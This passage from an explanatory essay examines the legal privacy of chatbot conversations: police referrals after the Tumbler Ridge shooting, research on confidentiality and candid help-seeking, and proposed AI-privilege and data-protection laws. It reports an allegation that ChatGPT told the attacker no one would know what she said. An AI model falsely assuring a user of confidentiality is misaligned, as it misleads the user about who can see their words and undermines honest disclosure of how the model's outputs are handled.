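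Corley ruled only that OpenAI had failed to make its case in a dispute over sealing, and another judge could reach a different result on a fuller argument.

If the Act does not apply, the consequences reach far beyond Tumbler Ridge:

- In a civil case, the other side could subpoena a chatbot company directly for someone's conversations instead of having to get them from the user. Maria's employer could go to OpenAI, and she would have to rely on the company or a judge to object.
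- Police would lose one reason to get a warrant, and a prosecutor might try a subpoena instead. The Fourth Amendment could still require a warrant. The Supreme Court required one for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), even though a phone company held them, but it hasn't decided the question for chatbots.
- The company could disclose chats voluntarily, subject to its own promises, state law and foreign law.

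If the Act applies, OpenAI would have had a better reason to refuse the New York Times's demand for 20 million conversations, since the Act has no exception for civil discovery. Adams's estate might also need consent from Soelberg's estate to get his chats. This would protect ordinary users, but victims and newspapers would lose evidence.

Lee thinks there is a strong argument that the Canadian constitution's ban on unreasonable searches covers chatbot conversations, though she knows of no appeal court that has directly decided the question. The ban would restrict the police but not a company that chooses to report someone.

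### When OpenAI tells the police

Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the company told the police about a threat to others only if it was imminent, and that requirement was the problem in Tumbler Ridge. People who write about violence over many months rarely give a date. According to the complaints, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she enjoyed thinking about a mass casualty attack but had never acted on it.

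After the attack, OpenAI changed its criteria for referring cases to police. In a letter to the Canadian government in February 2026, it said that a user no longer had to reveal a target, a means and a time before reviewers could refer the case. It said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June 2025. It also said it would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who return.

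It is unclear how much has changed in practice. OpenAI's published standard still refers to an imminent and credible risk, so a lot depends on how reviewers interpret those words. British Columbia's suit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). But OpenAI did report Darren Zhou, the Florida man who threatened his ex-girlfriend, to the FBI within about two months of the first threats.

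#### A therapist's duty without a therapist's privilege

A company policy is different from a legal duty. OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

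The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the man and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

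OpenAI's argument is plausible under current law. In the chats made public so far, Van Rootselaar named places more than particular people, and American courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another adult's crimes. But the result is bad for the public, because people who confide in ChatGPT don't get the privilege they would have with a therapist, and the people they threaten aren't protected by the duty a therapist would have.

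#### Should companies report more?

One argument for wider reporting is that a chatbot company may know something nobody else does, and police can't ask for a chat they don't know exists. Police may also be able to connect the chat with other information. The RCMP had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, so a report would have been about someone they already knew of. Much of the loss of privacy had also happened before OpenAI's staff discussed a referral, because they had already read her messages.

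The case against is mainly about numbers. Violent fantasies are common and attacks are very rare. Suppose that a million users write violent fantasies in a year and ten of them will attack someone. Reviewers correctly identify nine of the ten, and wrongly report only 1% of the rest:

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 mistaken reports

Only about one report in 1,100 would then concern a real attacker. If a stricter rule caught only five of the ten but cut the error rate to one in 10,000, there would be about 100 mistaken reports, and roughly one report in 21 would be right. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, a stricter rule would miss more attackers and a looser one would send the police to thousands of people who were writing a novel, venting about a boss or describing intrusive thoughts that horrified them.

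A mistaken report to the police can send armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis, which is dangerous, and the report may stay in a police file. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police are the main threat to them. If a company routinely reports more kinds of speech, those governments will press it to report to them too.

Reporting by one company also has limited reach. Van Rootselaar said she would switch to another AI when ChatGPT became less useful, and some models run on a person's own computer, where no company sees the conversations. Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help at all.

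US law might also restrict wider reporting. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it allows a company to voluntarily give a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A vague worry about someone's state of mind wouldn't qualify, though the company could still share the messages if the user's acceptance of its terms counted as consent. The emergency exception is written for American agencies, so a company warning a foreign police force would probably be safer going through the FBI.

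The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't require a much looser rule. The plaintiffs describe months of repeated messages about violence, activity that OpenAI thought serious enough to ban the account, and two internal recommendations to call the police. A rule that covered sustained interest in real attacks, and left the decision to a trained person, would have caught this case without making OpenAI report everyone who has a dark thought. It would help if the first call could go to a mental health crisis team where one exists. OpenAI could also publish how many users it refers each year and how many of those referrals were justified, to show whether the new criteria are too loose or still too strict.

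## Studies of confidentiality and candid help-seeking

If people expected chatbot companies to call the police more often, some would probably tell the chatbot less. The Supreme Court relied on a similar prediction in *Jaffee v. Redmond* when it made conversations with therapists privileged in federal court. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that the thought of a future lawsuit keeps many people out of therapy or makes them less honest in it. Researchers have tested parts of this question in medicine, on the open web and, more recently, with chatbots.

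Fear of exposure could change how people seek help in three ways. A man who drinks too much and sleeps badly might ask a chatbot about his sleep but leave out the drinking, and so get bad advice. He might ask nothing and get no advice. Or he might take the problem to another chatbot, a helpline or a doctor, which could leave him better off. Many studies measure only what people say they would do.

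### Promises of confidentiality in medicine

Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban California high schools to hear one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. Depending on the version, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would go back.

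Of the students promised confidentiality, with or without exceptions, 46.5% were willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. A direct comparison of the two percentages doesn't quite rule out chance, although the researchers' own statistical model did. The effect on willingness to go back was larger, at 67% against 53%. That figure was 72% for students promised complete confidentiality and 62% for those told about exceptions, so mentioning the exceptions put some students off but still seems to have worked better than making no promise.

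The trial tested only promises of confidentiality. No participant heard the doctor warn that a court might see the notes, so the trial can't show how much such a warning would deter candid help-seeking.

In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high school students in Massachusetts, 25% said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among students with a regular doctor, 86% would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would take private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs to them. Some of the students who wouldn't take these questions to their regular doctor might have gone to a different clinic.

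Reddy and colleagues (2002) asked 950 girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment. Only 1% said they would stop having sex, so most would still need the care.

Worries about confidentiality can also push people toward a service. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked teenage boys who have sex with men about joining a trial of HIV-prevention drugs. More than half feared that a daily pill would make their parents ask questions, and boys with more such worries were less willing to join (a correlation of −0.45). But some wanted to join because they could get tested without their parents knowing. Chatbots probably gain users in the same way,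 since a teenager can ask one about HIV without booking an appointment or explaining a bill.

Doctors and therapists could encourage candor by discussing confidentiality with their patients. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, reports that even brief conversations seem to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive topics. It also cites a study in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

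### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, which showed how much internet data the agency collected. Researchers could then compare what people read and searched for before and after the disclosures.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles, such as the one on car bombs, before and after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Views fell suddenly after the revelations, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

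The most obvious objection is that part of the drop may be fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which sent many people to articles about terrorism. View counts also don't show whether readers stayed away because they were frightened, were bored, or had found another website.

Marthews and Tucker studied Google searches in 11 countries for 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the US, searches also fell for terms people considered personally sensitive, which are closer to the content of intimate chats.

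Both studies support the idea that some people avoid a subject when they think someone is watching. They provide little evidence about candor, because a search term is a few words long and a person either types it or doesn't. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour can hold back in many smaller ways.

### When nobody seems to be listening

However, some evidence suggests that a machine can seem safer to talk to than a person. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

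The researchers recorded the sessions and people watched them later, but participants seem to have reacted to whether a person was listening at that moment. If chatbot users react in the same way, they will not worry much while typing that a lawyer might read the log in two years.

Confiding in a chatbot also removes some specific fears. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a blog about suicide, explains that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they expect that whoever they tell will call 911 and that the police will take them to a psychiatric hospital. Alerts to parents or a trusted contact bring back part of that fear, even though OpenAI has said it doesn't report adults' self-harm to the police.

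Other experiments contradict Lucas. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small increase in disclosure, even though people may have suspected that they were talking to a bot. As its title suggests, *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* found that participants disclosed more when they wrongly believed they were talking to a human than when they knew it was a chatbot. In real ChatGPT conversations, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns when the system behaved in a human-like way and in 20% when it didn't. Personal subjects may draw out warmer replies, though, so the human-like behavior may not be the cause.

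One way to reconcile these results is that people open up to a listener who responds like a person but can't judge them or tell anyone. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) fits this idea. It compared a chatbot that presented itself as a companion that remembered past conversations with one that presented itself as a stranger each time. When people started by talking about their feelings, they were more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When they started with factual questions, that advantage disappeared, and people enjoyed talking to the familiar chatbot more. The experiment varied only what the chatbot seemed to remember, and a company can keep the same log in both cases.

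### Worried users who keep typing

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Eighty-two percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

Researchers call this gap between worries and behavior the privacy paradox. The law professor Daniel Solove argues that it isn't a paradox, because taking a risk in one situation doesn't show that a person places little value on privacy in general. This seems right for people in distress. Someone having a panic attack at 2 a.m. may care a lot about privacy and still confide in a chatbot.

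Tran and colleagues also showed each person 30 invented scenarios in which their chats went to someone else. People found a scenario more acceptable if the company had asked for consent, made the chats anonymous or removed personal information. Whether the chats went to a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, nor did whether they were used for training AI or for advertising. This suggests that users care more about how a company handles their chats than about training, but the study measured opinions about sharing, not how much people typed.

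*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a similar study of 846 people in China. Many told a chatbot about their health despite their worries, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that it would keep the information confidential. Participants considered sharing much less acceptable if someone would store the data or pass it on.

Ignorance explains part of the gap. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that 53.8% of users did not know that their data could help improve a model, and 76.5% weren't sure whether they could opt out. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo with a nearly identical figure for training, 53%. The survey also found that 75% didn't know or weren't sure that law enforcement can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo markets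 itself on privacy and benefits when people worry about this, so the 75% figure needs confirmation from an independent survey.

Deterrence may look weak now because people can't react to a risk they haven't heard of, and it may grow as more chats like R.K.C.'s appear in the news.

### What people who use chatbots for support leave out

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed interviews, with 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. About half said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach, so many of them would probably have gone without help if they hadn't used a chatbot.

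Seven of the 21 thought that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US law on the confidentiality of medical records, covered their chats. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the businesses that handle records for them, and most chatbot companies are none of these. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms, "what I click to agree and submit", included the same promise. Those terms more likely permitted disclosure, and a judge can count such terms against the user, as happened in Heppner.

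If a third of the people who confide in chatbots believe that the law protects their conversations, their openness doesn't show how they would behave if they knew it didn't. This weakens one argument against a new privilege, that people already confide in chatbots without one.

Kwesi and colleagues found that ten participants withheld or disguised details. One left out names and exact dates, and another asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book and then talked about herself through the character. Such precautions make it harder for a stranger to identify the user from a leaked conversation. They protect users much less in a lawsuit, where the other side already knows whose account it is.

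The other eleven took no precautions, some for more than one reason. Seven said relief now mattered more than possible harm later, five thought precautions were pointless, and five hoped their data would help other people.

There is less evidence about people who switch services. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), several participants had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy terms at the time, and one used Claude "almost exclusively" for mental health and wellness. Switching companies is easy, but the new company can change its terms, as Anthropic did in 2025.

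*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed first-year applied psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot conversations. They may have been embarrassed, or just not thought the conversations worth mentioning. But if students tell a chatbot things they don't tell their therapist, making them afraid to use it could lead them to tell no one.

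### People with the most to lose

**Abortion.** *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Of those nine, six said they avoided asking chatbots about abortion because of the legal risk, and two had asked or would ask. Of the nine in other states, five would ask and four would not, and some of the four feared legal consequences.

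One woman in Tennessee said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't." She did not want to share that information. Others asked vaguer questions and accepted vaguer answers. One participant created a separate account to ask about period cramps and used a private browser window and a VPN, which hides a user's location.

A woman in Ohio, where abortion is legal, described her symptoms to a chatbot during an abortion at home and asked how much bleeding should worry her. A woman in Texas with the same bleeding has more reason not to ask, and she may also be afraid to call a doctor, which can put her in physical danger.

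With nine people in each group, the interviews can't show how common this is. Kaleva and colleagues also spoke only to people who already used chatbots for these subjects, so they would have missed anyone the risk had kept away completely.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. One participant said that a survivor of domestic violence needs to find support and then "delete it all before your partner searches your device". Another worried that honesty about mental health could end with "the police showing up at your house". Deleting a chat helps hide it from a partner but may not prevent a police visit, because the company's reviewers may already have read it.

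Journalism student Chelsea Lubbe and Ray Epstein, who campaigns against sexual assault, argued in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) that the order to keep deleted ChatGPT logs could drive survivors away. A survivor often starts by asking whether what happened counts as assault, and a defense lawyer could later use that question to attack her account. The danger is plausible, given how lawyers have used other people's chats, but Lubbe and Epstein offer no evidence that survivors have stopped asking. In *Expectations of youth victims of violence regarding health care professionals*, teenagers in South Africa said they expected health workers to keep their disclosures private, so survivors do care about privacy in other settings.

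No study appears to cover parents in custody disputes, although they have one of the clearest reasons to hold back. A parent's drinking, depression and temper are relevant when a judge decides who can better look after the child. If a mother types "I can't cope with the kids anymore" to a chatbot, the father's lawyer can offer the message as evidence of her own statement. Research on postnatal depression has found that some mothers hide their symptoms because they fear losing their children. Parents in a custody case probably have the same fear if they know that a court can see their chats.

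### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have told chatbot users different things about training, storage or court access and then measured what they typed.

The 2026 study by Kwesi and colleagues is the closest one on training data. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls, one at a time, by how much the control would change their willingness to use an imagined chatbot. A switch to opt out of training did much worse than a button to delete conversations, with 0.31 times the odds of a higher rating for willingness and 0.25 times the odds for feeling protected.

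Many participants did not understand the switch, and others first learned from it that the company might train on their chats. This suggests that news about training puts people off. But the study compared the switch with deletion, so the ratios don't show whether having the switch makes people less willing to use a chatbot. About one participant in six doubted that any control would give meaningful protection.

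Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, gave 768 college students in China one of four descriptions of a university chatbot. A privacy promise raised students' average intention to use it from 3.28 to 3.66 out of 5, about half a standard deviation. The average was 4.00 when the description also warned that the chatbot can't replace a professional, and students were also more willing to seek professional help. Unlike the exceptions in the 1997 trial, this warning did not discourage students, perhaps because it concerned the chatbot's abilities rather than who could read the chats.

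Gautam's bachelor's thesis, *Do Privacy Policies Matter?* (2025), came closer to a real conversation by having a voice chatbot ask participants personal questions. Half of them first heard a summary of a privacy policy. The summary had no detectable effect on how willing they were to answer, but the study had only 26 participants, and Gautam calculated that 204 were needed. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) had students use a simulated ChatGPT with and without a panel of privacy notices, which shows that researchers can run such tests without a company's help.

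A better experiment would recruit adults who already use a chatbot for emotional support and assign them at random to five groups. Each group would see a different notice before the first message.

| Group | Notice |
|---|---|
| Control | None beyond the usual screen |
| Storage | "We keep this chat until you delete it, and for up to 30 days afterward." |
| Training | "We may use this chat to train our AI unless you opt out." |
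| Court | "A court can order you or us to hand over this chat." |
| Protection | "We will delete this chat when you close it and will not train on it." |

Every notice would have to be true, so the company or university running the chatbot would have to delete the last group's chats. All groups should see a crisis line number, in case a notice frightens off someone in danger.

The study should measure separately who stays away, who tells less and who takes the problem elsewhere. Researchers would count the people who close the window without writing anything as staying away. To measure who tells less, they would ask participants a week before the chat to mark on a confidential list any private matters troubling them, such as drinking, abuse or self-harm. Software would then check whether the chat mentions any of these and keep only a yes or no. Two weeks later, a short survey would ask whether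 participants had taken the problem to another chatbot, to a person or to nobody.

The sample has to be much larger than in most of these studies. Suppose that a notice changes the share of people who mention a private matter by as much as the doctor's promise did in 1997, from 46.5% to 39%. For an 80% chance of detecting that, with a correction for comparing four notices with the control group, each group needs

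(2.50 + 0.84)² × (0.465 × 0.535 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.075² ≈ 965 people

or about 4,800 in all. If the real effect is only three percentage points, the total rises to about 30,000. That is a lot for a university but very few for OpenAI.

Even that sample could include too few of the people with the most to lose. If 2% of participants were in a custody dispute, each group of 965 would have about 19 of them, not enough to show even a large effect. The researchers would have to recruit these parents separately, for example through family lawyers, and would also need separate samples of abuse survivors and of women in states that ban abortion.

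## Proposals to protect intimate chats

Some lawmakers, lawyers and companies want a legal privilege that would keep intimate chats out of evidence, and others want laws that limit what companies do with them. A few companies are building systems that would store chats in a form that even they couldn't read.

### The case for an AI privilege

On June 5, 2025, about three weeks after Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, Sam Altman posted on X that the company had been thinking about "something like 'AI privilege'". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In July he told a podcast that OpenAI could have to produce users' "most sensitive stuff" in a lawsuit, according to Kumar's *'Not covered under legal privilege'* (2025).

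Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argued more fully that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it benefits from their openness, and that the same protection should apply to AI because people now bring it the same problems. He said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this. Such a privilege would also have helped OpenAI resist the New York Times, which gives the company a second motive but doesn't make the argument wrong.

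The best scholarly case for protection is narrower. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) argues that existing law already protects some chats about legal problems. Attorney-client privilege covers some conversations with people who aren't lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that the privilege could cover an accountant whose help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with a lawyer. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter and saw no real difference between an interpreter the lawyer chose and one the client brought along.

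On this reading, Judge Rakoff was wrong to put so much weight on whether Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Heppner could have argued that he needed Claude to organize his facts before talking to his lawyers. He might still have lost, because some courts say convenience isn't enough, and because Rakoff also found the chats weren't confidential. The legal site Lawfare criticizes the confidentiality finding. Law firms keep privileged documents in the cloud without losing the privilege, as long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect them.

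The same reasoning could help a patient who uses a chatbot to work out how to tell her therapist about an assault, but it wouldn't help people who confide in a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist.

Roth and Wexler also describe two general justifications for a privilege. One is that people wouldn't make damaging admissions without it, so courts lose little evidence by recognizing it. The other is dignity, the idea that someone in legal trouble should be able to talk to at least one person who is on their side. The dignity argument doesn't require proof that a privilege changes behavior, which no experiment has tested, but it does assume that the confidant is a person.

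### Robbins's objections

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins argues that chatbot conversations have none of the four elements he finds in every recognized legal privilege: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of confidentiality, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. A therapist who betrays a patient's confidence can lose their license, while a chatbot company can rewrite its terms, as Anthropic did in 2025.

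Robbins argues that the law protects relationships and shouldn't extend that protection to a machine's imitation of one, however good. Calculators do some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. A diary isn't privileged either, so it would be odd to protect the same words because someone typed them into ChatGPT. He also warns that people could run damaging material through a chatbot to hide it from the other side.

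Some of these objections have good answers. A legislature could create the duty of confidentiality, and Robbins himself wants laws that restrict companies' use of sensitive chats. Courts already deal with laundering, since sending an old document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, and they could apply the same rule to chatbots.

Robbins's point about public benefit is harder to assess. He says people already disclose sensitive things to services without a privilege, so the gain from adding one is speculative. But some of those people wrongly believe the law protects them. The objection that chatbot users lack the relationship a privilege requires has no good answer. Federal judges are unlikely to overlook it, because the Supreme Court has told them to create privileges sparingly and refused to create one for academic peer review in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*. Any AI privilege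 will therefore probably have to come from legislators.

### What a privilege law would have to settle

Arizona came closest in 2026. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) proposed in one sentence that a communication with an AI be privileged if the person "would have been entitled to privileged communication" with a human professional. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, told a committee that people need "a full and frank conversation" to get good medical or legal help, and that the bill would let courts work out the details (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*).

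The House passed the bill 53 to 4 on February 23. The Senate's judiciary committee held it in March, and it died in June, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Even if it had become law, it would not have helped someone in Heppner's position, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in criminal cases.

Leaving the details to the courts is risky because people can't rely on a privilege whose limits are unknown. A legislature would have to decide at least four things.

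**Which chats it covers.** Arizona's test depends on whether the same conversation with a human would have been privileged, which is often unclear. Ryan Schaefer asked ChatGPT what would happen if he had smashed several cars, a question a client might ask a lawyer. R.K.C. could have asked a therapist what his father meant, or just as easily an uncle, who has no privilege. *AI Privilege*, an explainer from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, adds that a law would need rules for chats with several purposes and for what the chatbot remembers between conversations.

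If intimate chats were privileged, the user could presumably waive the privilege, as a client can. Parents often make this decision for a young child, which is a problem when the chat is about the parent. After the user's death, the estate would probably decide, since the Supreme Court held in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death.

The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) notes that the state's behavioral health privilege doesn't apply when a client is in "clear and imminent danger to self or others". HB 2410 didn't say whether that exception would also apply to chatbot conversations. If it did, a user could lose the privilege by becoming suicidal. It would be better to let the company call for help in an emergency but still keep the chat out of later lawsuits. Roth and Wexler would also leave room for evidence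 of crimes, such as the chats of a suspect in the Florida killings of two college students, who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to hide what he had done.

A privilege for chatbot conversations could protect the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI refused to give Suzanne Adams's estate the full chats of the son who killed her. If a privilege covered those chats and survived his death, OpenAI could have refused in court too, unless his estate consented. The law would therefore need an exception for suits claiming that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and it should stop companies from invoking the privilege for their own benefit.

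The International Center for Law & Economics argues that it is hard to justify keeping chats from a judge while the chatbot's maker reads them for training or advertising. A credible privilege might have to forbid that use. In his essay, Altman offers to protect chats from OpenAI's employees, with exceptions for serious threats, but doesn't offer to stop training on them.

A well-drafted AI privilege might have protected some of R.K.C.'s chats. He sued in a California state court, so a California privilege would have applied. The state's therapist privilege has an exception for patients who put their own mental condition at issue, and an AI privilege would probably include the same exception. The social media companies could then still have obtained his chats about anxiety and depression. But they would have had to persuade a judge that the exception also covered his question about the settlement,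 and they might have failed.

### Laws on the data itself

Robbins prefers confidentiality laws to a privilege. For chats about mental health self-help, crisis support and help after sexual assault, he would have legislators limit what companies collect and keep, and give courts narrow access. He would also require short storage periods by default and an opt-in before companies train on sensitive conversations. This seems sensible, but one of his own objections applies to it. He says courts can't sort billions of mixed conversations by purpose, and his plan also needs someone to decide which chats are sensitive.

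Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, regulates a type of product, which avoids the need to sort chats. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that people would reasonably take to offer therapy. With some exceptions, their makers can't sell or share what users type. ChatGPT probably falls outside the definition. California's SB 903, still pending in August 2026, would ban companies from advertising chatbots as therapy and set rules for AI in formal care (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*). If companies marketed fewer products as therapists, fewer users might assume that their chats were confidential in the way therapy is.

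#### Health data and data brokers

A U.S. House bill, the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, would define health data to include inquiries made through "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". It would ban data brokers, companies that trade in information they didn't collect from people themselves, from selling or sharing such data, and ban anyone from passing it to them. Violators could owe up to 15% of their parent company's yearly revenue. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version in July with three cosponsors.

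According to a press release from Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, the bill would also stop brokers from collecting the data, but the House text bans only selling and other transfers. Warren and others introduced an earlier version in 2022, so the bill is far from certain to pass.

The bill could affect chatbot platforms that send users' prompts to outside trackers, if those trackers resell the data. It wouldn't stop OpenAI from training on a message about a miscarriage, storing it for years or giving it to a court. It allows disclosure when a person authorizes it, but the authorization must meet a standard borrowed from medical privacy rules, which is much stricter than tapping "Accept".

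#### Consent, storage and warrants

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a broader model law written for three advocacy groups. Companies couldn't train on adults' chats without "affirmative consent", or on minors' chats at all. Refusing would have to be as easy and as visible as agreeing, accepting general terms wouldn't count as consent, and companies couldn't give worse service to people who refuse. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up wouldn't meet these requirements because its switch was already on.

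The model law would also ban the sale of chats, limit storage to ten years and prohibit chatbots from claiming that a conversation is confidential. ChatGPT would have broken that last rule if, as alleged, it told the Tumbler Ridge attacker that no one would know what she said.

Lawmakers have started to use the model. New Jersey's A5607 cuts the storage limit to two years and sets penalties of $5,000 per violation. It passed its first committee in October and went to a second, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Ross Barnes, an AI consultant, supported the bill's approach but warned Giella that rules shouldn't freeze technology that changes every quarter. A federal version, introduced on July 9, would also let users delete their stored chats, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the three groups behind the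 model (EPIC, 2026).

Companies can object that they need distressed people's chats to make their models safer. The model law largely accommodates this objection, because its definition of training excludes changes that "address identified risks of harm to users." A company could therefore train a model on someone's suicidal messages without consent, as long as the purpose was safety. This may well save lives, but it would leave the most intimate chats least protected.

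These laws would have done little to protect the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case. ChatGPT was 13 months old when the Times sued, so a two-year limit wouldn't yet have deleted anything. After that, OpenAI had to preserve relevant evidence, and the model law allows storage that other laws require. A 30-day limit would have deleted most of the sample, but also most of the chats that Adam Raine's parents found after his death.

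Requiring users' consent for training might have given OpenAI a better argument that the Stored Communications Act covered their chats, because the Act's protection may depend on whether users allow training.

The warrant rules would also not have covered most of the known cases. The FBI already had a warrant for Heppner's home, Schaefer let the police search his phone, and R.K.C.'s opponents used civil discovery. Prosecutors do sometimes seek chats from the company. Roth and Wexler note that in *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors were defending a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts in June 2026. The model law would require a wiretap warrant, which is harder to get than an ordinary one because police must normally show that other methods have failed or would probably fail.

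Whether a warrant rule also restricts companies' voluntary reports matters more. The model text limits what the government can compel, so a company could still call the police. According to EPIC's summary, the federal bill would prevent companies from giving law enforcement access without a warrant. The summary mentions no exception for emergencies. Without one, such a law might have made it illegal for OpenAI to tell the FBI about Darren Zhou's threats to his ex-girlfriend.

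Robbins cites Europe as evidence that strong privacy law doesn't require a privilege, because the GDPR gives people rights over their data but doesn't keep AI chats out of court. That is weak evidence for the US. Most European courts don't order discovery as broad as American courts do, so Europeans have had less need for such a privilege in civil cases.

### Chats the company can't read

Under all these laws, the company still holds the chat. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a company generally can't be forced to hand over what it can't access. How much the company can access depends on the product's design.

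A temporary chat offers the least protection of this kind because it still reaches the company's servers, and the 2025 preservation order covered ChatGPT's temporary chats too. A judge can also order a company to start keeping data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California made a file-sharing search site save user data that until then had only passed through its servers' memory.

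Some models run entirely on the user's phone or laptop, so no company receives the conversation. Models that fit on a phone are weaker than those in data centers, which matters if someone is describing an overdose. The chat may also remain stored on the device, where police and opposing lawyers already find many chats.

Sealed computing is meant to keep chats with a large model private. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The user's device checks a signed report from the chip showing which software is running, then encrypts the message so that only that software can open it. The model writes its reply inside the protected area, and the software encrypts the reply and erases the unencrypted text.

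Several companies have made promises along these lines:

- When Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it said that its servers would delete a request after answering it and that its own staff couldn't read it.
- Proton's chatbot Lumo, launched in 2025, encrypts saved chats so that Proton says it can't open them, though its servers must process each message in readable form.
- Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses sealed computing for the conversation itself.
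- OpenAI said in November 2025 that its long-term plans for ChatGPT included encryption on the user's device. Altman had already promised features that would keep chats private even from employees.

Processing chats in a sealed area of a chip offers limited protection. Researchers have broken the protections on some of these chips, usually with physical access to the machine. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that data can also leave the sealed area when the chatbot uses an outside tool, saves a memory or sends a chat for human review. A company can also weaken its safeguards later. A court could still get the copy on the user's device, and probably account details and times of use from the company.

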